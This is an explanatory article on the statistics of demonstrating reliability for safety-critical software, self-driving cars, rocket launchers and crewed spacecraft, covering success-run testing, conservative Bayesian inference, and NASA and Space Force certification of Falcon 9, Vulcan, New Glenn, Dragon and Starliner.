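The formula requires a fixed design. Suppose a system passes 299 trials without a failure, but engineers replace a valve after the first 200. The 99 trials of the new design show only 97% reliability at 95% confidence. All 299 trials count only if the new valve did no harm. Design changes can do a lot of harm, as the new foam on the Space Shuttle's tank did.

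*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. A cautious tester can count the failure and assume that the repair achieved nothing, but must then run more tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures for software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to give a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. After one failure, the total needed rises to 9,229.

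Trials must also be independent. Suppose 299 igniters pass their tests, but they came from ten production batches, and every igniter in a bad batch fails. The test has then sampled only ten batches, so the 95% upper limit on the share of bad batches is 26%, not the 1% that 299 independent passes would give. Weaker dependence matters too. Salako and Muhammad cite work on a model in which each result can depend on the one before, and small departures from independence greatly changed what testers could claim.

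Test conditions have to match those of use, including how often each condition occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car for which adverse conditions make up 9% of situations in summer and 14% in winter. If the car is unchanged and fails only in adverse conditions, its failure rate in winter is 56% higher than in summer tests.

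Engineers can often guard against differences between test and operating conditions by testing a mechanical part at loads well above those expected in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because software tends to fail when a particular combination of events occurs, not when some measurable stress gets too high. For example, a harsher version of some other test would not have found the timing fault that froze the Shuttle's computers.

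Finally, somebody has to recognise every failure, including quiet ones like the Shuttle's leaking booster seals.

A modest reliability claim can meet all these conditions. The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, at first needed its protection software to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. The regulators accepted this less demanding target based on the quality of the development work and on analysis of the code. Testers ran the software through a large set of realistic demands only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 at high confidence. Testing for the original target would have taken ten times as many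 demands.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Regulators hold critical systems on airliners to a far stricter standard of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would then have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

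Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method avoids the long testing needed to show very high reliability. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, which would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

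Fixing faults along the way does not shorten the test enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they had removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic, because nobody has evidence that the trend holds so far beyond the data.

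Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its parts, but it helps less when the parts tend to fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams may make similar mistakes or find the same inputs difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

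That experiment used fairly unreliable programs, and Butler and Finelli show that testing reliable ones would not reveal whether their failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that any given pair fails together once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century and would probably see no joint failure. They would have no reason to doubt independence, and their estimate of the joint failure rate would be too low by a factor of 1,000.

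The one exception is a system that seldom has to act. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target needs only 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save much time by running it faster than in real use. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides whether each result was correct.

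Littlewood and Strigini's own argument in 1993 was Bayesian. If an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

This is Laplace's rule for continuous time. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

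A favourable prior can support a much stronger reliability claim than the test alone, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants an even chance that it will last another million. One prior that gives this result already put the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four points.

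Neither paper denies that such reliable systems exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were down for only three minutes a year. But they claim that nobody can know a new system is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time. They also found limits in every other kind of evidence they examined. A good development process may have produced only a handful of earlier systems, and a mathematical proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings that may be wrong. Combining such evidence helps, but much less than they needed.

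They are often credited with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They rejected this in 2011 because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. A launcher doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an airliner's controls, but its builders still can't demonstrate the reliability it needs because each flight is too expensive.

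### The worst prior that fits the evidence

If tests cannot supply the evidence, it has to come from the prior, but a full prior distribution contains far more detail than any engineer can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part that the engineer can defend. The engineer states one or two beliefs, such as "I am 50% sure that this software has no faults". Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the least favourable result that any of them gives after the tests.

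Take that 50% belief, and suppose the engineer will not say how bad the software is if it does have faults. Let x be its failure probability per demand in that case. After k clean demands, the chance that it fails on the next one is

0.5x(1 − x)^k / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)^k]

Before any tests, the worst x is 1 and the risk is 50%. After 50 clean demands, x cannot be 1, because the software would have failed already. A very small x would add little risk, so the worst value is in between, at about 2.5%. Software that fails on 2.5% of demands would get through 50 without a failure 28% of the time, so the engineer's doubt falls from 50% to 22%. The risk on the next demand is then 22% of 2.5%, or 0.55%. No other prior that fits the engineer's belief gives a higher risk.

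| Clean demands | Worst case, 50% sure of no faults | Worst case, 90% sure of no faults | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 12 |
| 50 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 52 |
| 100 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 100 |

The belief helps even more over a long life. Fault-free software handles any number of demands without failing, so the chance that the software never fails is at least 50%. Littlewood and Strigini found that a clean test supports only about as much future operation as the test itself. The method supports more because it starts from a prior belief, which they said would be necessary.

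That belief needs its own evidence. One source is the share of similar programs, checked in the same way, that turned out to have no faults. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects such figures, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The belief is more plausible for a short program that does one thing than for a rocket, whose parts can break even if the design is perfect.

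Bishop and colleagues also consider a weaker belief, in which an engineer is 99% sure that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 2,000 but doesn't claim that it might be zero. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the 99% at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% at certain failure. The risk is then 1.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Fifty clean demands lower it to 0.057%. Further clean demands can't bring it below 0.05%, because the worst prior never puts any weight below 1 in 2,000.

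The result before testing matters most for a system that has never operated. Without trials, an engineer cannot claim a chance of failure smaller than their doubt about the belief behind the claim. To claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure based on a belief that the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the engineer would have to be 99.91% sure of that belief.

Under this method, a single failure removes all confidence in the software if the engineer's only stated belief is that it may have no faults. The failure shows that it has faults, and no other stated belief rules out software that almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad show that no number of later successes restores any confidence unless the engineer had already stated further beliefs, for example that the failure probability is very probably small but not zero.

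They also compared the method with the uniform prior by keeping that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure probability and assuming the worst-case distribution within each range. For the 46-demand claim, the required number of failure-free demands rose from 4,602 to between 39,000 and 47,000. So although the uniform prior looks neutral, most of its apparent strength here comes from a smooth shape that nobody has evidence for.

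The worst prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the highest risk of failure on the next demand does not give the highest risk over the next thousand. Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying a cautious figure for one demand by the number of demands, since the result may no longer be cautious.

### How far a self-driving car has to drive

These calculations have a practical use in assessing self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In a much-cited 2016 study, the RAND Corporation used the classical method to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they match that rate. The rule of three gives the same distance.

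Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. If an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the developer has succeeded, the car needs 69 million clean miles, compared with 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

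The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the developer's goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles must multiply them by 2.11. The two failure rates differ by about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so the car must drive ln(2.11)/(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or 69 million, miles without a failure. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence would need 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

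When Zhao and colleagues wrote, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads. Even the favourable answer was more than three times that distance. It also assumes 90% confidence that a new kind of car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest this confidence could come from simple, separately checked safety systems that stop the car when its main software goes wrong.

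Showing a rate of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles despite one death requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method. Much of that difference comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the lowest possible fatality rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% prior probability at that rate. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the conservative method's requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

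Developers also want to apply their record to a new city or software version. After 69 million clean miles in one city, an assessor who is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous still needs 19 million miles there. An assessor who is 80% sure needs 170 million, far more than in the first city. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city but only a comparison between the cities for the second.

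A 2026 study makes a more favorable assumption about the second setting but still finds that evidence from the first counts for much less there. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered a car that had driven without failure in winter and asked what that record showed about summer, when conditions are easier. The assessor was 90% sure that the car was no more likely to fail in summer, and 80% sure in each season that the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000 per driving situation. For a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in summer, 1,000 failure-free winter situations gave only as much support as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would have added little, because it could not remove the 10% doubt about whether summer was worse.

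Confidence in a system also depends on how much detail its failure log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If it fails once after a long clean run and the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further clean decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, confidence can drop to zero permanently, because the assessor's stated assumptions allow that a sound monitor would almost never fail in that way. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure. Leaving the type out of the log also avoids it, but makes the monitor look safer than the evidence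 allows.

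## How new launchers are certified

A launch licence deals with the risk to the public. The owner of an expensive satellite also has to decide whether a new rocket is likely to deliver it. For American government payloads, NASA and the Air Force (now the Space Force) make that decision by certifying launchers. No new rocket has flown often enough to demonstrate high reliability, so the agencies accept a short flight record if government engineers have also examined the design, the factory and the flight data.

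### Matching payloads to rockets

NASA first issued its policy, NPD 8610.7, in 1999. The current version, 8610.7D, dates from 2008, and NASA has extended it to May 2028. The policy sorts rockets into three categories, which NASA (2023) summarises in a fact sheet. Category 1 is for high-risk rockets with little or no flight history. Category 2 rockets are medium risk, with a "demonstrated reliability" of 89%, and Category 3 rockets are low risk, with one of 95%.

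NASA also sorts payloads by how much risk it will take with them.

| Payload class | Tolerance for risk | Rockets allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | Category 3 | James Webb Space Telescope, Europa Clipper |
| B | Low | Categories 2 and 3 | Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, Psyche |
| C | Moderate | Categories 2 and 3 | The TESS and SPHEREx telescopes |
| D | High | Any, including uncertified rockets | TROPICS weather satellites, ESCAPADE Mars probes |

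Flying low-cost payloads on a new rocket doesn't make the rocket any safer, but it limits the loss if the rocket fails. In November 2025, for example, the ESCAPADE probes launched on the second flight of New Glenn, a large rocket built by Blue Origin.

The military has fewer payloads that it is willing to risk. *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013), the Government Accountability Office's review of the Air Force's scheme, reported that most national security payloads were in Class A. Air Force officials thought they were unlikely to move many to a lower class, partly because of the stigma of calling a mission less critical. New companies, which needed flights to win launch contracts, therefore had trouble getting them. The Air Force offered them two research missions and agreed to count commercial launches of the same rocket toward certification.

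### Fewer flights for more review

In 2011 NASA, the U.S. Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, agreed on a common framework based on NASA's policy. Their *Coordinated Strategy for New Entrant Launch Vehicle Certification* sets out several paths to each category. The table also uses the success-run formula to show what the flights alone would demonstrate about reliability if none failed.

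| Category | Successful flights required | Main government review | Reliability shown at 50% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ground tests and a quality audit | – | – |
| 2 | 6 in a row | Flight data and safety only | 89% | 61% |
| 2 | 3, with 2 in a row | Audits and a design certification review | 79% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | Audits and engineering boards for each subsystem | 50% | 5% |
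| 3 | 14 in a row | Flight data and safety only | 95% | 81% |
| 3 | 6, with 3 in a row | Audits and a design certification review | 89% | 61% |
| 3 | 3, with 2 in a row | Audits, subsystem boards and an analysis of the whole vehicle | 79% | 37% |
| 3 | 2 in a row | Audits and acceptance of every main design review | 71% | 22% |

A company whose rocket has flown 14 times in a row without failure doesn't need a government audit of its factory. If the rocket has flown only twice, the agency must accept each main design review, starting with the one that set the rocket's requirements, and audit the finished hardware. On every path to Categories 2 and 3, the agency also evaluates the rocket's design reliability and checks its flight margins.

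Some certification paths allow failures. As the framework is worded, a rocket that fails once and then succeeds three times meets the three-flight requirement. One failure in four flights supports only 61% reliability at 50% confidence, compared with 79% for three successes in three flights.

All the flights must use the same configuration, which the agencies define as a particular combination of main stages. The definition excludes strap-on boosters, so a company can change the number of boosters without restarting the count.

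The Air Force required Category 3 for its main national security missions, but the agencies can adapt the requirements to each rocket. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020), the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon Heavy in June 2018. Falcon Heavy had flown only once by then, four months earlier, and every Category 3 path requires more flights. The Air Force's rules let its commander certify a rocket before the company has finished all the design checks, if he is confident that it can finish them in time. Falcon Heavy also shares many parts with Falcon 9, which the Air Force had already certified.

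### What two flights show

NASA's labels of 89% and 95% apply only to the paths that rely on flights alone, and only at 50% confidence. Two successes in two flights support 71% reliability at 50% confidence, but only 22% at 95% confidence. An average new rocket would pass that test more often than not. In Yoo and Kim's record, 72% of first flights and 81% of second flights succeeded, so both would succeed about 58% of the time.

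The Department of Defense Inspector General equates Category 3 with a design reliability of 98%. Demonstrating that reliability in flight would take 35 consecutive successful launches, even at 50% confidence. The figure therefore has to come mostly from calculation and engineering judgement, and risk calculations for new rockets have tended to be optimistic.

The record of similar rockets can provide part of the evidence. With the prior fitted to Cross and Vesely's figures, the chance of failure on the next flight is 4.8% after two successes and falls below 2% after seven. To justify a 98% chance of success after two successful flights, the review would have to provide as much evidence as about five more successful flights, or 46 more if the prior were uniform.

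The framework accepts 2 flights instead of 14 if the launcher undergoes extra review, which implicitly treats the review as a substitute for 12 successful flights. That is more than the ten flights that Cross and Vesely would credit to a perfect assurance programme.

### Falcon 9

Falcon 9 took the three-flight path. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the upgraded rocket, version 1.1, had made all three flights in five months. The U.S. Air Force accepted the last two flights in July 2014 (*SpaceX Falcon 9 v1.1 Flights Deemed Successful*, 2014) but did not certify the rocket until May 2015. The Air Force reported in *Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center Certifies SpaceX* that it spent more than $60 million and assigned 150 people to the work, which included 700 audits.

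The Air Force missed a December 2014 deadline for certifying SpaceX, and its secretary asked a retired general, Larry Welch, to find out why. Welch concluded that officials had run the process like a detailed design review, raising more than 400 issues and dictating changes to the company's organisation (Shalal, 2015, *U.S. Air Force overstepped bounds in SpaceX certification*). He also criticised SpaceX for assuming that its launch experience would be enough to win certification.

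On 28 June 2015, a month after certification, a Falcon 9 broke up while carrying cargo to the space station. SpaceX blamed a defective piece of steel in a strut. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) accepts that as a credible cause, but finds manufacturing damage and faulty installation equally credible. Its main technical finding is that SpaceX made a design error by using an industrial-grade cast part in a critical place, at very low temperatures, without adequate testing or the safety factor of four that the manufacturer recommended.

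The difference between a flawed strut and an unsuitable one matters for judging the certification. Reviewers reading drawings could not have seen bad steel inside one strut, but a design review is meant to catch the choice of an unsuitable part. The Air Force's review had not prevented that mistake. NASA's launch staff had also gained "deep insight" into the same version of the launcher through work on its Category 2 certification.

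A stricter flight requirement would have delayed certification, though partly by luck. The path that relies on flights alone requires 14 flights without a failure, and version 1.1 had completed 13 before it failed on the 14th. But a rocket with exactly 95% reliability has a 51% chance of at least one failure in 14 flights, so many acceptable rockets would also fail that test.

The Air Force did not withdraw the certification. General Samuel Greaves, who had granted it, first wanted to know whether the fault was a one-off or systemic. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rockets and Due Process*, he argued that "18 successful launches ought to mean something". Five of those launches used an older version of the rocket. Greaves told Breaking Defense that the Air Force could decertify a company if an assessment found that it no longer met the requirements.

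In January 2016, the Air Force updated the certified configuration to include the next version, Full Thrust, which had flown once. The decision looks good in hindsight, since Falcon 9 has had only one failure in flight since then. But two agencies had not found the problem with the strut, and it had not shown up in 13 clean flights of version 1.1.

### Vulcan

United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, developed Vulcan to replace its Atlas V and Delta IV rockets. The Space Force certified it in March 2025 after two flights. The table compares the certifications of Falcon 9 and Vulcan, using the Air Force's figures for Falcon 9 and the U.S. Space Force's figures for Vulcan from *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan* (2025).

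| | Falcon 9, 2015 | Vulcan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification flights | 3 | 2 |
| Certification criteria | 125 | 52 |
| Separate tasks | More than 2,800 | More than 180 |
| Major subsystem reviews | 21 | 18 |
| Hardware and software audits | 700 | 114 |

Under the framework, Vulcan should have needed more review than Falcon 9 because it had flown less. By these counts, it received much less review. Officials may have divided up the work differently, and Welch had urged them to stop treating certification as a detailed design review. ULA's long record with earlier rockets probably also replaced some of the checks. If so, the Space Force was relying on a third kind of evidence, the developer's experience, which is not in the table of paths.

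Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, counted as a success even though the nozzle of one solid-fuel booster failed. Aviation Week reported that engineers traced the failure to a manufacturing defect in the nozzle's insulator. The investigation helped delay certification by several months.

The first national security mission on Vulcan succeeded in August 2025. On the next flight, in February 2026, one of the solid boosters malfunctioned again. The rocket still delivered its Space Force satellites, but the Space Force paused national security launches on Vulcan. Investigators were still looking for the root cause that August.

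Vulcan returned to flight on 15 November 2026 with 40 internet satellites for Amazon, and failed to reach orbit. According to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026), the solid boosters, which had improved nozzles, seem to have worked normally. The first stage produced too little thrust from just after liftoff, and the second stage could not make up the difference. *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (Wall, 2026) reports that too little propellant had reached the first-stage engines, for reasons ULA had yet to establish. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* (2026).

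The known problem was therefore in the boosters, but the mission appears to have been lost to a different problem, which the work on the boosters did not prevent. The boosters had trouble again in February, which suggests that the repair before certification was incomplete, unless the two boosters had unrelated faults.

The Space Force does not appear to have withdrawn Vulcan's certification, but the space analyst Todd Harrison asks how long ULA will need to get the rocket "certified again" for sensitive payloads (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*).

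### New Glenn

New Glenn had flown three missions when a rocket being prepared for the fourth exploded on its launch pad during an engine test on 28 May 2026. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) reports that the fault began in the main oxygen valve of one of the rocket's seven BE-4 engines. Blue Origin designed a small modification that it could fit to existing engines, and aims to fly again in January 2027. Novelly reports that New Glenn has not yet made all the flights it needs for certification.

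The explosion shows a weakness in counting flights. New Glenn never left the ground, so its record still consists of three missions. The success-run formula therefore leaves the explosion out, although reviewers can take it into account. The explosion is not a case of the scheme approving a bad rocket, because the Space Force had not certified New Glenn.

ULA said that Blue Origin would also modify the engines on Vulcan, which uses two BE-4s and had been certified 14 months before the explosion. The engines on the two rockets are not identical, and the change may be only a precaution. But if Vulcan's valves had the same weakness, it went undetected through the design reviews, the audits and four flights.

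By May 2026 the two rockets had flown 29 BE-4 engines in total, counting reused engines once per flight. Even if all 29 had worked perfectly, this would show with 95% confidence only that an engine is at least 90% reliable.

### What a review is worth

The best argument for the scheme is that reviewers can find defects that a flight count would miss. A rule that counted only successes would have passed Vulcan as soon as its second flight reached orbit, but the Space Force waited for an explanation of the rocket's nozzle defect. Another example comes from the Falcon 9 accident investigation rather than from certification. NASA's investigators found that SpaceX had supported a propellant line with wire ropes that were not pre-stretched, against the manufacturer's advice. The ropes had nothing to do with the accident, and the rocket had kept flying with them.

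The objection is that nobody has measured how many flights such a review is worth. Falcon 9's review raised more than 400 issues, but once engineers correct a defect on the ground, nobody can observe whether it would have caused a failure. Some of those issues may have been fatal flaws, or nearly all may have been harmless.

The later flights of certified rockets give some evidence about the 98% figure. The Air Force and Space Force have certified three new launchers under the scheme: Falcon 9, Falcon Heavy and Vulcan. Each rocket's first three flights after certification make nine in total, and two of those nine failed. Two or more failures in nine flights would happen 1.3% of the time if every flight had a 98% chance of success, and 23% of the time if every flight had a 90% chance.

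This comparison is somewhat unfair to the scheme. Three flights is a convenient cut-off because Vulcan has made only three since certification, but it means that Vulcan's count ends on a failure. Neither lost rocket was carrying a national security payload. Certification covers the design and the company's methods, and the military separately checks each rocket before it launches one of its own satellites. The nine flights are evidence against 98% reliability for newly certified rockets in general, but much weaker evidence about flights that also receive this check.

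They also cannot show whether the reviews helped, because no comparison group of similar rockets went without them. Suppose deep review cuts the failure rate on a rocket's third flight from 5% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 590 reviewed rockets and 590 others. By the end of 2019, the world had launched only 240 rocket families.

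A cheaper method would be to have two teams review the same rocket separately and compare their lists of defects. If each team finds 20 defects and 10 are on both lists, each has probably found about half of the total, so there are about 40 defects and neither team has found about 10 of them. NASA and the Air Force both reviewed Falcon 9, but they had agreed to share data and avoid duplicating work, which saves money but makes comparing their lists less informative. Even two separate teams would tend to miss the same subtle defects, so the estimate of how many remain would probably be too low.

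## How crewed spacecraft are certified

NASA certifies a new spacecraft as human-rated before it routinely carries astronauts. The process combines design rules, test flights and a limit on the probability of losing the crew. Engineers calculate whether the spacecraft meets that limit, because no crewed spacecraft flies often enough to demonstrate this through its flight record.

### The human-rating rules

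NASA's main certification rules are in directive NPR 8705.2, which covers the Orion capsule and its rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out a version for lunar landers and other deep-space vehicles. Under that version, NASA certifies a design for a particular kind of mission. Before each flight, managers check that the actual vehicle and flight plan stay within what NASA certified. A major design change, or a problem in flight that exposes a gap in the original review, can require NASA to certify the affected parts again.

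The design must survive any single failure that would otherwise be catastrophic. The rules exempt structures and the walls of pressure vessels, which are impractical to duplicate, if they meet strict safety margins. Software is harder to protect by duplication, because every computer running the same program can hit the same fault at once. Designers can add a different backup system or show that the crew would have time to restart the computers. Otherwise they must justify accepting the risk.

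NPR 8705.2 also requires two limits on risk to the crew, a threshold and a goal. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) defines the threshold as the highest risk NASA will tolerate on early flights, and the goal as a lower risk that it considers acceptable for repeated missions. A programme that has not reached its goal must keep improving safety, but the directive does not specify how quickly. NASA uses two limits because the first version of a spacecraft is usually too dangerous for long-term use, and engineers learn what to fix by flying it.

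Even when a vehicle meets the threshold, NASA expects it to be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means that engineers should keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

The limits depend partly on what engineers think they can achieve. Under Bayt's rules, programmes should start from the record of similar systems, estimate an achievable risk for the mission, and may then add a margin. The limit for a Moon landing can therefore be much looser than the one for a flight to the space station.

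### Four figures for the space station flights

In 2014 NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX built the Dragon capsule, which flies on Falcon 9, and Boeing built Starliner, which flies on Atlas V. Their contracts defined loss of crew as the death or permanent disability of at least one person on board. Published accounts give four different limits on the probability of such a loss.

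| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Launch alone, and separately re-entry alone |
| 1 in 500 | Launch and re-entry together |
| 1 in 270 | The whole mission, including up to 210 days in space |
| 1 in 200 | The same mission, probably without credit for inspections in orbit and other procedures |

Spaceflight Now reported that draft standards NASA issued in December 2010 limited the risk to 1 in 1,000 for launch, 1 in 1,000 for re-entry and 1 in 270 for the whole mission. The first two limits add up to 1 in 500, which matches the figure for launch and re-entry combined in Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. Subtracting 1 in 500 from the whole-mission limit leaves a risk of about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit.

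Ed Mango, who ran the commercial crew programme, described the limits differently in an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2011). He gave 1 in 500 for launch and another 1 in 500 for re-entry. Those add up to 1 in 250, which would exceed the whole-mission limit before counting any time in orbit, so 1 in 500 makes more sense as the combined figure. Mango said NASA wanted separate limits so that a company could not use a very safe launch to make up for a weaker re-entry system. He also said the whole-mission limit was no stricter mainly because debris or a micrometeoroid could hit the spacecraft during the 210-day mission. The crew might not notice damage to the heat shield until re-entry.

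The origin of the 1 in 200 figure is less clear. Wall, in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026), takes it from a report by NASA's inspector general, which applies it to the same 210-day mission. It may date from March 2015, when a revision of NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) changed the loss-of-crew value and how it was to be verified. Most likely, each company's design had to reach 1 in 200 by itself, and inspections in orbit and other procedures reduced the risk by about a quarter, to 1 in 270.

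### Compliance by calculation

NASA compares the mean loss-of-crew probability from a probabilistic risk assessment with the limit of 1 in 270. Demonstrating that limit through flights alone, even at 50% confidence, would require 187 missions without the loss of a crew, which would take more than 90 years at the rate Dragon has carried NASA crews, about twice a year.

Dezfuli and colleagues point out that the limits are meant to apply to the actual risk, including failures that the analysts missed. They cite a finding that the Shuttle's unknown and underappreciated risks were at first at least three times as large as its known ones. If the same were true of a new capsule, its calculated risk would have to be about 1 in 1,080 for the actual risk to meet the limit of 1 in 270. NASA calculated the risk as 1 in 276 for Dragon in 2020 and 1 in 295 for Starliner in 2024. Missed risks could therefore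 add only about 1 in 12,000 for Dragon and 1 in 3,200 for Starliner before the total exceeded the limit.

The calculations may still be useful for comparison. NASA specified methods like those it had used for the Shuttle, whose calculated risk was about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. By this measure both capsules are about three times safer, which could be true even if all the calculated risks are too low. But the Shuttle figure came after thirty years of fixes, while the capsules were new and probably had more undiscovered faults.

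GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) also found that officials across NASA had several ways of assessing the risk of losing the crew, which could give different results. GAO recommended that NASA decide before certification how it would judge whether a spacecraft met the loss-of-crew limit, and later write down what it had learned from using such a limit. NASA agreed to write down the lessons but had not done so by August 2025, because it was waiting for Starliner's certification review.

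*Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that NASA's safety advisory panel warned in May 2017 that both capsules might fail to meet the limit. That November, the programme's deputy manager, Lisa Colloredo, told a NASA committee that both companies would probably meet it or come close enough for NASA to accept a variance. According to SpaceNews, she said that trying to meet the limit had led the companies to strengthen their heat protection and do more parachute tests. Protection against debris remained the hardest part, and NASA was also working to improve its model of the debris risk.

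Both final assessments came within 10% of the limit. Engineers may have improved the designs until they passed, and Colloredo's examples show that they did make real improvements. Or analysts may have kept revising their assumptions until the total was low enough. The final figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Under Bayt's rules, a calculated value cannot by itself establish that a system is safe. It is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other parts include test results, design margins and operating history. NASA (2025) describes a wider move toward safety cases and away from relying mainly on compliance with detailed rules.

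### Testing Dragon and Starliner

Both companies had to fly their capsules to the station, first without a crew and then with one. They also had to show that the capsules could escape from a failing rocket.

| Test | Dragon | Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from the launch pad | May 2015: succeeded | November 2019: succeeded, but one of three main parachutes did not open |
| Flight to the station without a crew | March 2019: succeeded | December 2019: did not reach the station; May 2022: succeeded |
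| Escape during flight | January 2020: succeeded | Boeing relied on analysis |
| Flight to the station with a crew | May to August 2020: succeeded | June 2024: reached the station; returned empty in September |
| Certification | November 2020 | Not yet certified |

These flights were too few to demonstrate a risk of 1 in 270, but under Bayt's rules engineers also use test flights to check the models behind the other calculations. If temperatures and loads in flight match the predictions, engineers have more reason to trust those models in untested conditions.

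The abort tests have similar limits. Dragon passed both of its tests. Under the success-run formula, two passes in two tests demonstrate only 71% abort effectiveness at 50% confidence. Neither test involved escaping from a rocket that was already exploding. In the January 2020 test, Dragon separated on a planned signal, and the Falcon 9 broke up afterwards.

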